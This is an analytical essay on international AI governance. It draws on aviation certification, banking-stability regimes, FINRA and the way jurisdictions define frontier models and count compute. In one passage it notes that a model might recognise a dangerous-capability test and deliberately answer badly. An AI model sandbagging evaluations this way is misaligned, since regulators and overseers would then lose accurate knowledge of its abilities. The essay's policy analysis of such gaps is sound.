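5. Members may also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. A certificate would be necessary to buy them but might not be sufficient.

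A small country might not be able to afford its own AI inspectors. The organisation could monitor companies there at the government's request, while the government kept the power to punish them. This would cost less than building a separate agency in every country, and foreign buyers might trust the results more.

The organisation could start without a treaty, because each member would enforce the import ban through its own laws. That may be an advantage now. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) observes that formal treaties were more likely to win support at the end of the Second World War, when ICAO was founded, than they are today.

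If enforcement were a condition of membership, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into law before it could get a certificate. Trager and colleagues warn that this could make the system brittle. If an important market left, other members might drop the requirement too, and the system could collapse.

Another advantage of certifying countries rather than inspecting companies is that a developer would show its secrets only to its own government. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. For example, a compute threshold has to keep up with developers' gains in efficiency. Trager and colleagues suggest estimating those gains from test scores and training compute, without seeing the algorithms. For more sensitive matters, a country could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reason, though others might then be less willing to adopt it.

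### A country that fails its audit

Imagine a country called Norvia, where one company sells an AI model for engineering design. Norvian carmakers use the model to design brakes. The law requires the company to test each new model for dangerous abilities, but the regulator has only four technical staff, and the company released its last two models before anyone had read the test results. International auditors give Norvia a year to fix these problems, but it fails to do so and loses its certificate.

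Members then stop buying the model and any car designed with it. The carmakers can switch to a model from a certified country, which is expensive but lets them keep exporting to members. The AI company can't avoid the ban this way, and it also can't buy the newest chips for its next model.

Suppose the company earns $1 billion a year abroad after costs, and 60 per cent of that comes from members. The ban costs it $600 million a year, while a competent regulator would cost Norvia $50 million, so fixing the problem is worthwhile. But if members accounted for less than 5 per cent of those earnings, the ban would cost less than the regulator. The scheme therefore needs some large markets from the start. Norvia might also resist if delays to the company's models under the new rules lost the company more than $600 million a year to foreign rivals.

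Members could start with a milder penalty, like the FAA's, that let Norvia's company keep selling its current model but barred it from releasing a new one to customers in member countries. An AI company would soon lose customers if it couldn't release new models, though an airline can operate for years on the same timetable. The rule would have to allow security fixes, or known flaws would remain in the model. The company might also be allowed to sell through a partner in a certified country if that country's regulator took responsibility for testing the model, much as a downgraded country's airline can hire a properly supervised aircraft and crew.

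The ban would be much less effective against the United States. The FAA has power over foreign airlines because they want American passengers. In AI, the United States is the main seller, and a country that banned American models would deprive its own businesses of many of the best ones. Members might threaten to exclude Norvia but find reasons to keep certifying a larger supplier with similar failings.

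### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, as American law allowed. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

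Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's judgement. Article 33 requires a country to accept visiting aircraft with valid foreign certificates, and separate agreements make it easier for a country to approve a foreign design for its own airlines. These arrangements avoid much duplicate testing, but they allowed one regulator's mistake to spread around the world.

But countries had kept the power to withdraw their trust, and they used it. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, both before the United States. When the FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, European regulators did their own review and did not clear it until January 2021.

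Jurisdictional certification of AI could fail in the same way. The international organisation would rely on a national regulator, which might rely on a developer to test its own model. The United States would probably have passed an audit of its laws and staffing in 2017, since the FAA was judging other countries' regulators at the time. An AI organisation should therefore repeat a sample of the tests that national regulators accept. Members would also need the right to suspend recognition immediately, as they did with the MAX. Suspension would work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

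### What would the auditors test?

Aviation regulators have engineering tests that experts trust. For example, the structure of a large airliner must withstand, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. AI has no comparable test of whether a model is safe. Trager and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on countries first agreeing sufficiently on minimum standards and how to evaluate models.

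The organisation could begin by asking whether a country's regulator can demand a developer's test results and stop a release, whether it has enough qualified people, and whether it has ever used its powers. ICAO's auditors ask similar questions, and these would remain useful as models changed. But a country could answer all of them well while relying on tests that missed a dangerous ability. Its certificate would show that the government was supervising its companies, but buyers should not take it as proof that the companies' models were safe.

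### Stopping a service at the border

An airliner is easy to find and cannot land secretly at a major airport, whereas an AI service reaches customers over the internet. A government could order internet providers to block the service, app shops to remove it and banks to refuse payments, but determined users could disguise their location or download a model from elsewhere. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls will have to evolve.

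The ban would work better on large organisations than on individuals. Hospitals, banks and carmakers sign contracts, keep records and have a lot to lose from breaking the law. A government could require them to list the AI systems they use and fine them for using uncertified ones. The foreign company might then lose most of its income even if thousands of individuals still used its model, and that loss would put pressure on its government. The ban would do much less to keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

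Goods made with AI are a harder problem, because nothing about a finished brake shows which model helped design it. The timber trade has a similar difficulty, since a customs officer can't tell from a plank whether the forest was well managed, so it certifies each company that handles the wood. Trager and colleagues point to methods for marking digital files and tracing their history, but the mark is lost if an engineer retypes a design or copies a few lines of code. A rule covering every product made with any help from AI would be nearly impossible to enforce. Members would do better to limit it to AI services and products that contain an AI system.

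### Would trade law allow the import ban?

Trager and colleagues think it probably would. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let countries restrict trade to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism. WTO judges would consider how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how much the ban restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. The rules also favour restrictions based on international standards, which the new organisation would supply.

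A dispute about shrimp suggests a difficulty with banning imports from uncertified countries. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the way it applied the ban, partly because it shut out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat's home country was not certified. The United States then made its rules more flexible and tried seriously to negotiate with the affected countries, and in 2001 the judges accepted the revised ban.

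A ban on all AI from uncertified countries would have the same flaw, because it would exclude carefully tested models along with recklessly developed ones. The ban would be easier to defend if a certified country's regulator could vouch for individual models. But this would also remove some of the pressure on an uncertified government to get certified, because its best companies could export anyway.

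Members could instead invoke the WTO's national security exceptions, as Trager and colleagues also suggest. But since 2019 WTO panels have insisted on reviewing such claims, and members would struggle to show that a friendly country with too few AI inspectors is a security threat. It is also uncertain how far existing trade agreements cover AI.

A country with a large market might go ahead regardless of WTO rules. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a case can therefore often leave it unresolved by appealing. Its trading partners could still retaliate with tariffs, which may be a stronger deterrent than a legal ruling.

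## What does the financial-stability regime do, and could it be done for AI?

Regulators in most large economies hold banks to similar safety standards, although no treaty requires it. They agree on the standards in committees, write them into their own national rules and review one another's work. They reserve their toughest rules for about 30 banks whose collapse would hurt other countries. A similar approach to AI would put extra duties on the few companies that everyone else relies on.

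### Three bodies without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks. Central bank governors created it in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed partway through its currency trades and left foreign banks with losses. Its best-known standard is the capital ratio. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The ratio divides capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A bank with €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets must have at least €45 billion of the best-quality capital, and regulators restrict its dividends and bonuses if it has less than €70 billion.

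The Financial Stability Board (FSB) watches the whole financial system for the G20 and coordinates the bodies that write standards. Its members include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB, 2026). It cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. Members promise to adopt the agreed standards and to let officials from other countries review how well they have done so.

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. More than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to its standards, and assessors from other countries judge each one's laws and how well it enforces them. The FATF updates two public lists three times a year. The "grey list" is for countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them. The FATF asks all other countries to take precautions, such as extra checks on payments, when dealing with those on the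 "black list".

### How voluntary rules gain force

The European Union adopts Basel standards through legislation, and the United States adopts them through regulations from the Federal Reserve and other agencies. A bank that doesn't meet the standards then breaks domestic law, and its usual regulator can punish it.

Published reviews put some pressure on governments, but a powerful government can ignore them. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because an exemption let banks hold less capital against some derivatives. The EU kept the exemption after the review.

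The FATF's lists have more effect because banks and investors react to them. Foreign banks look harder at customers from a grey-listed country, and some stop dealing with them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The estimate may be too high, since grey-listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. But governments plainly want to avoid the list. After a critical review, South Africa amended five laws in December 2022. The FATF still grey-listed it two months later and gave it 22 improvements to make. It was removed from the list in October 2025.

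An international body could publish a similar list of countries that supervise AI badly. Insurers, lenders and business customers would decide how to treat companies there, so members would not need the import bans that jurisdictional certification relies on. The threat of being listed would work best against smaller countries. The FATF has never grey-listed the United States, although its 2016 review found fundamental gaps in American rules on identifying who owns a company. An AI body would probably be just as lenient with the largest AI powers.

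### How regulators score a bank

The Basel Committee decides which banks are "globally systemically important" by estimating how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives two reasons for treating these banks differently: their failure would hurt other countries, and a bank that expects a government to rescue it has reason to take bigger risks.

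At least 75 of the world's largest banks report figures on 13 indicators in five categories. For each indicator, regulators divide each bank's figure by the total for all the banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000, so a 1 per cent share scores 100 points.

An imaginary bank has total exposures, mainly loans and investments, of €2,800 billion. The total for the sample at the end of 2024 was €112,282 billion, so the bank scores 249 for size. It also has €800 billion of claims on people and companies abroad, out of a sample total of €26,525 billion, and owes them €600 billion, out of €21,778 billion. Those shares score 302 and 276, which average 289 for cross-border activity. The other three scores below are invented.

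| Category | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 249 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 289 |
| Interconnectedness | Dealings with other financial firms, securities issued | 238 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting, trading | 169 |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 249 |

Each category counts for a fifth of the result, and the average is 238.8, which rounds to 239. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sets out the score ranges, or buckets, that determine how much extra capital a bank needs. The last column shows the list the FSB published on 25 November 2026, as reported in Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

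| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including BNP Paribas and ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Bank of China |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Mitsubishi UFJ |

The imaginary bank belongs in bucket 2. If it has €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs another €15 billion of capital, which raises its total requirement from €70 billion to €85 billion.

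The list has the same 29 banks as in 2025, but BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down one. Under the timetable in the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a bank that moves up has until the January after next to raise the extra capital, so BNP Paribas has until January 2028. Banks on the list must also issue enough debt that would impose losses on investors, rather than taxpayers, if the bank collapsed. They have to plan for their own orderly closure and face stricter supervision.

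Supervisors may override the formula in exceptional cases. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a lower requirement for its own bank than to seek a higher one. An AI committee could copy this rule, since governments would be tempted to seek leniency for their national champions.

The list covers both American and Chinese banks, so the two rivals have accepted a common measure for some of their most important companies, which is encouraging for AI governance. Chinese banks' combined score passed that of American banks for the first time this year (Mok, 2026, *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*).

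Banks have found ways to lower their scores. If the imaginary bank briefly reduced its complexity score from 249 to 199 at the end of the year, its average score would fall to 229, and it would drop into bucket 1 and need €5 billion less capital. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document* (2024) describes a plan to stop such "window-dressing" by averaging banks' figures over the year. An AI company could likewise move customers or computing work elsewhere just before a reporting date.

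The formula is also lenient towards banks that would be especially hard to replace. The Basel Committee capped the substitutability score at 500 because the category had affected some banks more than the Committee intended. As of the 2025 assessment, the cap had kept JPMorgan out of the top bucket for twelve years in a row, according to *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score*. A similar cap would be a mistake for AI, where the main worry would be customers who cannot switch suppliers.

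### Late adoption, lobbying and missing members

Countries can adopt a voluntary standard late or only in part. The Basel Committee agreed on reforms in 2017 and originally wanted them in force by 2022. Important parts were still not in force in the United States in 2026, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment letter on the federal banking agencies' Basel finalizations proposals*. American regulators have proposed their own version, which is stricter than the Basel standard in some places and looser in others. Jones Day's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* (2026) warns that other countries may relax their rules in response.

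The problem extends beyond the United States. A review by the FSB (2025) found significant gaps in how countries had carried out agreed reforms. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2025), Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, said the FSB would shift its attention from writing policy to monitoring what members do.

Banks also lobby hard. In 2023 American regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19 per cent. The banks campaigned against this, including with television advertising, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined an increase of about 9 per cent instead. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the average surcharge on systemically important American banks from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of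 capital framework*. Lobbying was probably not the only reason, since the United States had by then elected a government that favoured lighter regulation. American surcharges can also be well above the international minimum. Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring*, reported that JPMorgan's was twice what the Basel method required.

Poorer countries have little say in the regime. The FSB consults about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership through regional groups, which still leaves out roughly half the world's countries. In 2026 it appointed the governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank to advise on how these groups could contribute more, although Saudi Arabia is a G20 member (FSB, 2026). Many of the countries the FATF has grey-listed likewise had no vote on the decision. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to put less pressure on the poorest countries.

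### The Financial Stability Board's warning about AI

The FSB has recently begun to treat frontier AI as a threat to the financial system. In August 2026, Bailey warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. He called this the most immediate AI concern for finance. According to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026), he wrote that banks and their technology suppliers should prepare for an attack or failure that hits many firms at once through shared technology. Bailey also asked governments to support the safe release of models. Fitzgerald quotes him in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026) as saying that the risks "will not respect national borders".

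Bailey also worried that optimism about AI, high share prices and investors' borrowing could worsen a market fall (FSB, 2026). In October the board again named AI among the main risks, along with government bonds and private credit, as Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

The FSB's members can require banks to prepare for the loss of an AI supplier, but most have no authority over how a developer trains or tests its models. In November 2025 EU regulators went further with technology suppliers, designating 19 of them, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to European finance and putting them under direct oversight. They based the designations on how much banks and insurers depended on each supplier, a test similar to the one for systemically important banks.

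### Which AI companies would be on the list?

Daniel Stauffacher, a former Swiss diplomat who heads the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would apply the banking approach to AI as a whole. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), he argues that bank regulation is a better model for AI than aviation regulation. He says that after 2008, countries agreed on shared standards for the banks that could endanger everyone and left the rest of finance to national governments.

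His proposal has three layers:

1. Binding international rules would cover loss of control over frontier AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply only to systems trained with more than a set amount of compute, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, that also showed abilities well beyond earlier models.
2. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, incident reports and technical documentation.
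3. Each country would decide everything else, such as its rules on content, data and the use of AI in public services.

The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject the binding rules if they look like a way for the leaders to protect their position. He would therefore combine the rules with help adapting open models, shared regional computing centres and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. He compares this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian technology, and warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise.

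The narrow scope is attractive because a government could accept the first layer without giving up control of its schools or courts. But Stauffacher's first layer would be a binding agreement, which bank regulators do not have. The few countries with frontier developers could start as bank regulators did, by agreeing on a standard and writing it into their own laws. That would be quicker than a UN treaty, but it would leave most countries with as little say as they have over banking standards.

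His threshold also measures something different from the bank score. Training compute and dangerous abilities suggest how much harm a model could do, whereas the Basel formula estimates how much damage a bank's failure would cause. A small laboratory could build a very dangerous biology model that no business depends on, while a cloud company might host systems for thousands of hospitals and banks without training any frontier model. AI would therefore need one list for dangerous systems and another for companies that too many others depend on.

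Stauffacher's paper contains good evidence for the second list. He writes that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Companies may not know how dependent they are. A hospital, an airline and a payment firm could buy AI tools from three different suppliers, all of which rent the same model from one developer. If that model failed, all three would lose service at once.

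A score for AI companies could use their share of business customers, their sales abroad, the number of other products built on their models and how long customers would need to switch. It could not use the banks' scale, because the average score rises as the sample shrinks. The average is about 133 with 75 banks in the sample but would be 1,000 with ten AI companies, far above the top bucket.

Because the scores are based on shares, none would change if every bank doubled in size, although a collapse could do more damage. Similarly, a score based on market share could show which AI company others relied on most, but it would not rise if all models became more dangerous together. The list of dangerous systems would therefore need a fixed standard, such as a test result.

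### What could play the part of a capital ratio?

Capital absorbs a bank's losses whatever causes them, so regulators don't have to predict the next crisis. They can also calculate a bank's capital ratio from its accounts and compare it across banks. There are several possible substitutes for capital in AI, but none does all of this.

The most literal way to copy the financial-stability regime would be for AI developers to hold a reserve of money or buy insurance to pay for the harm their models cause. This would help victims of fraud or a faulty medical tool and give developers a reason to be careful, but it could not undo the release of a dangerous germ.

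Regulators could instead require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, but a company might relabel ordinary product work as safety research, and nobody knows how much a given share would improve safety.

A safety margin in testing would be closer to capital. Suppose experts thought a model would be dangerous if it scored 60 per cent on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. The rule could require stronger safeguards from 40 per cent, to allow for error in the test. However, the margin would offer little protection against a model that recognised the test and deliberately answered badly.

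Recovery time looks more promising for the list of companies that others depend on. A regulator could require a major AI supplier to show that its hospital customers could switch to a backup within, say, four hours, and could check this with a drill. Like capital, the backup would cost money to maintain and would be useful whether a cyberattack, a bankruptcy or a recall caused the outage. It would also make a recall easier to order, because a regulator might hesitate to suspend a faulty model that hospitals could not work without. But recovery time would not measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

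Bank regulators have also learned not to rely too much on numbers that companies calculate themselves. They let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same loans and found that differences in their estimates could move a 10 per cent capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. The 2017 reforms therefore limited how far a bank's own estimates could lower its capital requirement. An AI regulator could similarly give developers only limited credit for tests they design and run themselves.

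Even a correctly calculated capital ratio can mislead. Credit Suisse, then listed as a systemically important bank, reported a ratio of 14.1 per cent at the end of 2022, well above its requirement. Customers withdrew their money anyway, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the closure procedure that regulators had spent years preparing. Officials could also be too afraid to use an AI company's emergency plan in a crisis.

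### A stability board for technology

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection, made an earlier proposal based on the FSB. They call their approach "technoprudentialism", after the "macroprudential" work of protecting the financial system as a whole. Under their proposal, a scientific body would advise governments, the United States and China would seek ways to limit the spread of dangerous systems, and a Geotechnology Stability Board would deal with crises.

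National regulators and standards bodies would support the board. The board would look for weaknesses, pool expertise and coordinate the response when an AI system caused serious disruption. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which the two authors compare to systemically important banks. If someone put an extremely dangerous model online, the board could take it down or order national authorities to do so.

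The FSB has no such power over governments, so the new board would need a much stronger mandate than the FSB's. It would also struggle to remove a model that people had already downloaded. Bremmer and Suleyman want AI rules to be "watertight everywhere", because one badly governed country could endanger the rest. The record of the Basel reforms suggests that voluntary coordination won't achieve that. A board like the FSB would be more useful for spotting shared weaknesses and keeping regulators in touch during an emergency.

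One proposal would have AI companies sign international agreements alongside states, with states keeping a final veto. The companies know the most about their own models, so excluding them would make the rules worse. But banks lobby hard even when they don't belong to the bodies that set the rules. The Financial Stability Board consults banks without making them members, which seems safer.

### Why FINRA is a national model

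In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. AI developers would fund the body, which would check their models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

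FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because nearly all firms that trade securities for the public must belong to FINRA under American law. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

An AI body on this model could hire specialists at industry salaries and revise its tests faster than a government department. Government backing would also help companies coordinate a slowdown, since rivals that agreed among themselves to delay their products could break competition law. But FINRA has thousands of members to pay its fees, while an AI body might depend on five or six developers. Unless the law made membership compulsory, one of them could threaten to leave and take a large part of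 the budget with it.

FINRA has power only where American law applies. It can discipline a foreign firm that joins to serve American customers, but it has no authority over a broker in Shanghai who serves only Chinese clients. Similarly, an American AI body could set conditions for selling models in the United States, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from training a model or releasing its weights. Other countries would have no vote unless the United States gave them one, the complaint Chesterman and Hall made about Altman's US-led forum.

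The American body Hassabis proposes could still become part of an international system. It could agree on minimum standards with its counterparts in China, Europe and elsewhere, as bank supervisors do in Basel, if those governments set up similar bodies.

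## Which definitions would countries need to share?

Regulators cannot rely on a certificate from abroad unless they know what its terms mean. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. EU law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", but California law does not class it as a "frontier model". If the two governments exchanged lists of their most advanced models, this model would appear only on the EU's list, even though neither regulator had made a mistake.

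Countries largely agree on what an AI system is, but they disagree about which models need special rules. Agreeing on how to measure whether a model is dangerous is even harder.

### The OECD's success

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, began work on defining AI in 2018 and adopted a definition in May 2019. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, its members defined an "AI system" instead of "AI" because a system is more tangible and so more useful to lawmakers. Under the current wording, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

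The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The old version referred to "human-defined objectives", which suited a chess program better than a chatbot that learns some of its objectives by imitating human text. The new version allows for implicit objectives and mentions "content", so that it clearly covers generative AI. The OECD made the change then because the EU and Japan were working on their own rules and it wanted the definitions to match.

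Countries mostly share the OECD's definition of an AI system already. The Council of Europe (2024) copied it into its AI convention almost word for word, with "may influence" where the OECD has "can influence". The EU's AI Act keeps the same core but adds that a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had just dropped similar wording because readers might think it described one system whose autonomy changed over time. A California Assembly analysis shows that the state's definition of an AI model also follows the OECD's closely.

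Laws that define AI the same way can still cover different systems. A military targeting system is an AI system under the definition in the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the convention does not apply to it because national defence is outside its scope.

Governments could agree on this definition partly because it has few consequences on its own. It covers spam filters as well as frontier models, and the OECD accepts that laws may need further criteria to narrow it. Those criteria determine which companies have to do extra work, and governments have chosen different ones.

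### Who is covered now

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. The EU and the two American states use compute to identify the most advanced models. The Chinese rule in the table, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, works differently. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) covers this and other Chinese rules in its review of more than 40 regulatory documents.

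| | EU | California | New York | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Same as California | A generative AI service for the public in mainland China |
| Further test | The European Commission can designate other models | Most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Extra checks if the service could sway public opinion |
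| Legal status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2023 |

The EU also has a lower threshold for general-purpose models that don't pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ operations for a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

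China's measures apply to AI services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute went into the underlying model. The United States and China therefore could not settle their differences just by compromising on a compute threshold.

Even if governments set the same compute threshold, it could cover different models, because they count compute differently. The EU includes the compute a developer uses to generate private training data. California and New York mention the original training run and later fine-tuning, but not data generation. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold.

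The laws also start to apply at different stages of a model's life. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a company becomes a frontier developer in California as soon as it starts training a frontier model. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, but the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the *New York Times* found this exemption left the July attack on Hugging Face in a legal grey area. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may still cover models they never release.

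### A small model with a large teacher

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's compute total includes the compute used to generate its training data, unless the data are public, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

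Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ in total. A private model with 500 billion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10²⁴. The combined total of 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold.

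Now suppose the larger model wrote 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best fifth. The small model learns from the same amount of text, but the operations used to write the discarded text also count. Writing all 10 trillion tokens takes 10²⁵ operations, which raises the total to 1.18 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the developer published everything the larger model wrote, the total would fall back to 1.8 × 10²⁴. A developer could therefore avoid the threshold by publishing the text, which rivals could then use to build a similar model.

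All of these totals are far below 10²⁶, so neither American law would cover the small model. New York's original act covered some models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers removed this provision when they amended the act to match California's.

### Fine-tuning, tools and harmless giants

All three laws count fine-tuning by the original developer. If another company modifies the model, the European Commission generally holds that company responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 10²⁶. But removing a model's safety training, as Gomes describes, can make it much more dangerous with very little compute.

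A bigger gap is that a model can do more, with no increase in its training compute, if its owner connects it to a web browser or laboratory equipment or lets it work longer on each problem. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists access to tools among the possible grounds. The Californian and New York definitions have no equivalent.

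Some very large models have no dangerous capabilities. The EU and the two states exclude weather models of any size, because their rules apply only to models with a wide range of uses. California's version of this test requires broad training data and "generality of output" (Mayer Brown, 2025). But the test could also exclude a specialised model for designing viruses.

A large general-purpose model that performs poorly is harder to classify. Its developer can ask the Commission for an exemption by arguing that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence and obey the rules while it waits. The developer of a powerful model cannot argue for an exemption based on the model's safeguards. California's and New York's laws cover a large model regardless of how well it performs.

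China's measures would cover any of these models that a company offered to the Chinese public as a generative service, but not a dangerous model that its developer used only in-house.

### Ability, users and money

Regulators could instead decide which models to cover by measuring the models' capabilities. Capabilities are closer to what governments worry about, but they can't be tested until a model exists. Developers plan their compute in advance, so a compute threshold lets regulators prepare.

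EU law already refers to ability, but only relative to other models. The 10²⁵ threshold creates a presumption of "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission does not treat this as a fixed level, so a model could lose its status because a competitor released a better one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before. This definition would suit a list of leading developers better than a treaty about dangerous abilities.

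The number of users is a fair guide to how many people a failure could affect. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users there. But a model has no users before release, nobody can reliably count the people using a downloaded model, and a single user may be enough to cause a disaster.

Thresholds based on money are easier to audit. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. But a company that owns its chips may report lower costs than one that rents them, and the cost of training a given model falls as chips improve. New York has since adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California lawmakers had raised the revenue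 threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly, so the figure is a political compromise rather than an estimate of danger. The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a frontier model and escape most of the duties.

These measures would work better together. Regulators could use compute to decide which general-purpose models to test, and use the results to decide which of them count as dangerous. Specialised models, such as those for biology, would need a separate rule based on their purpose.

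### How two honest testers can disagree

Suppose countries agree to call a model dangerous if it can complete at least half the tasks in a test of hacking skill. One tester gives the model a single attempt at each task. The model has a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt, so it scores about 20 per cent and the tester declares it safe.

Another tester allows five attempts and counts a task as complete if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the model scores about 67 per cent and this tester declares it dangerous. The lower score fairly measures what a casual user would achieve, and the higher score fairly measures what a patient attacker would achieve.

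The testers could not fix this by converting one score into the other, because models with the same one-attempt score can have different five-attempt scores. A different model might be unable to do half the tasks but have a 40 per cent chance at each of the rest. It would also score 20 per cent with one attempt per task, but only 46 per cent with five, so both testers would declare it safe.

A shared definition of a dangerous capability would have to specify how hard testers try, because otherwise the country with the most skilled testers would probably find the most dangerous capabilities. It would fix the number of attempts and the time and tools available to the model, and specify whether testers may fine-tune it to bring out hidden skills and whether they test it with its safeguards on. The European Commission disregards safeguards when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk,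 so a tester who left them on would be measuring something else.

Testers who follow identical rules can still disagree by chance. Suppose the pass mark is 50 per cent, and two testers each draw 100 tasks at random from a large shared pool, of which the model can do 47 per cent. Each tester has about a 31 per cent chance of seeing a score of 50 or more, so the two will reach opposite verdicts about 43 per cent of the time. With 1,000 tasks each, they would disagree about 6 per cent of the time. Testers could instead treat any score close to the pass mark as inconclusive and test again, which would take less work.

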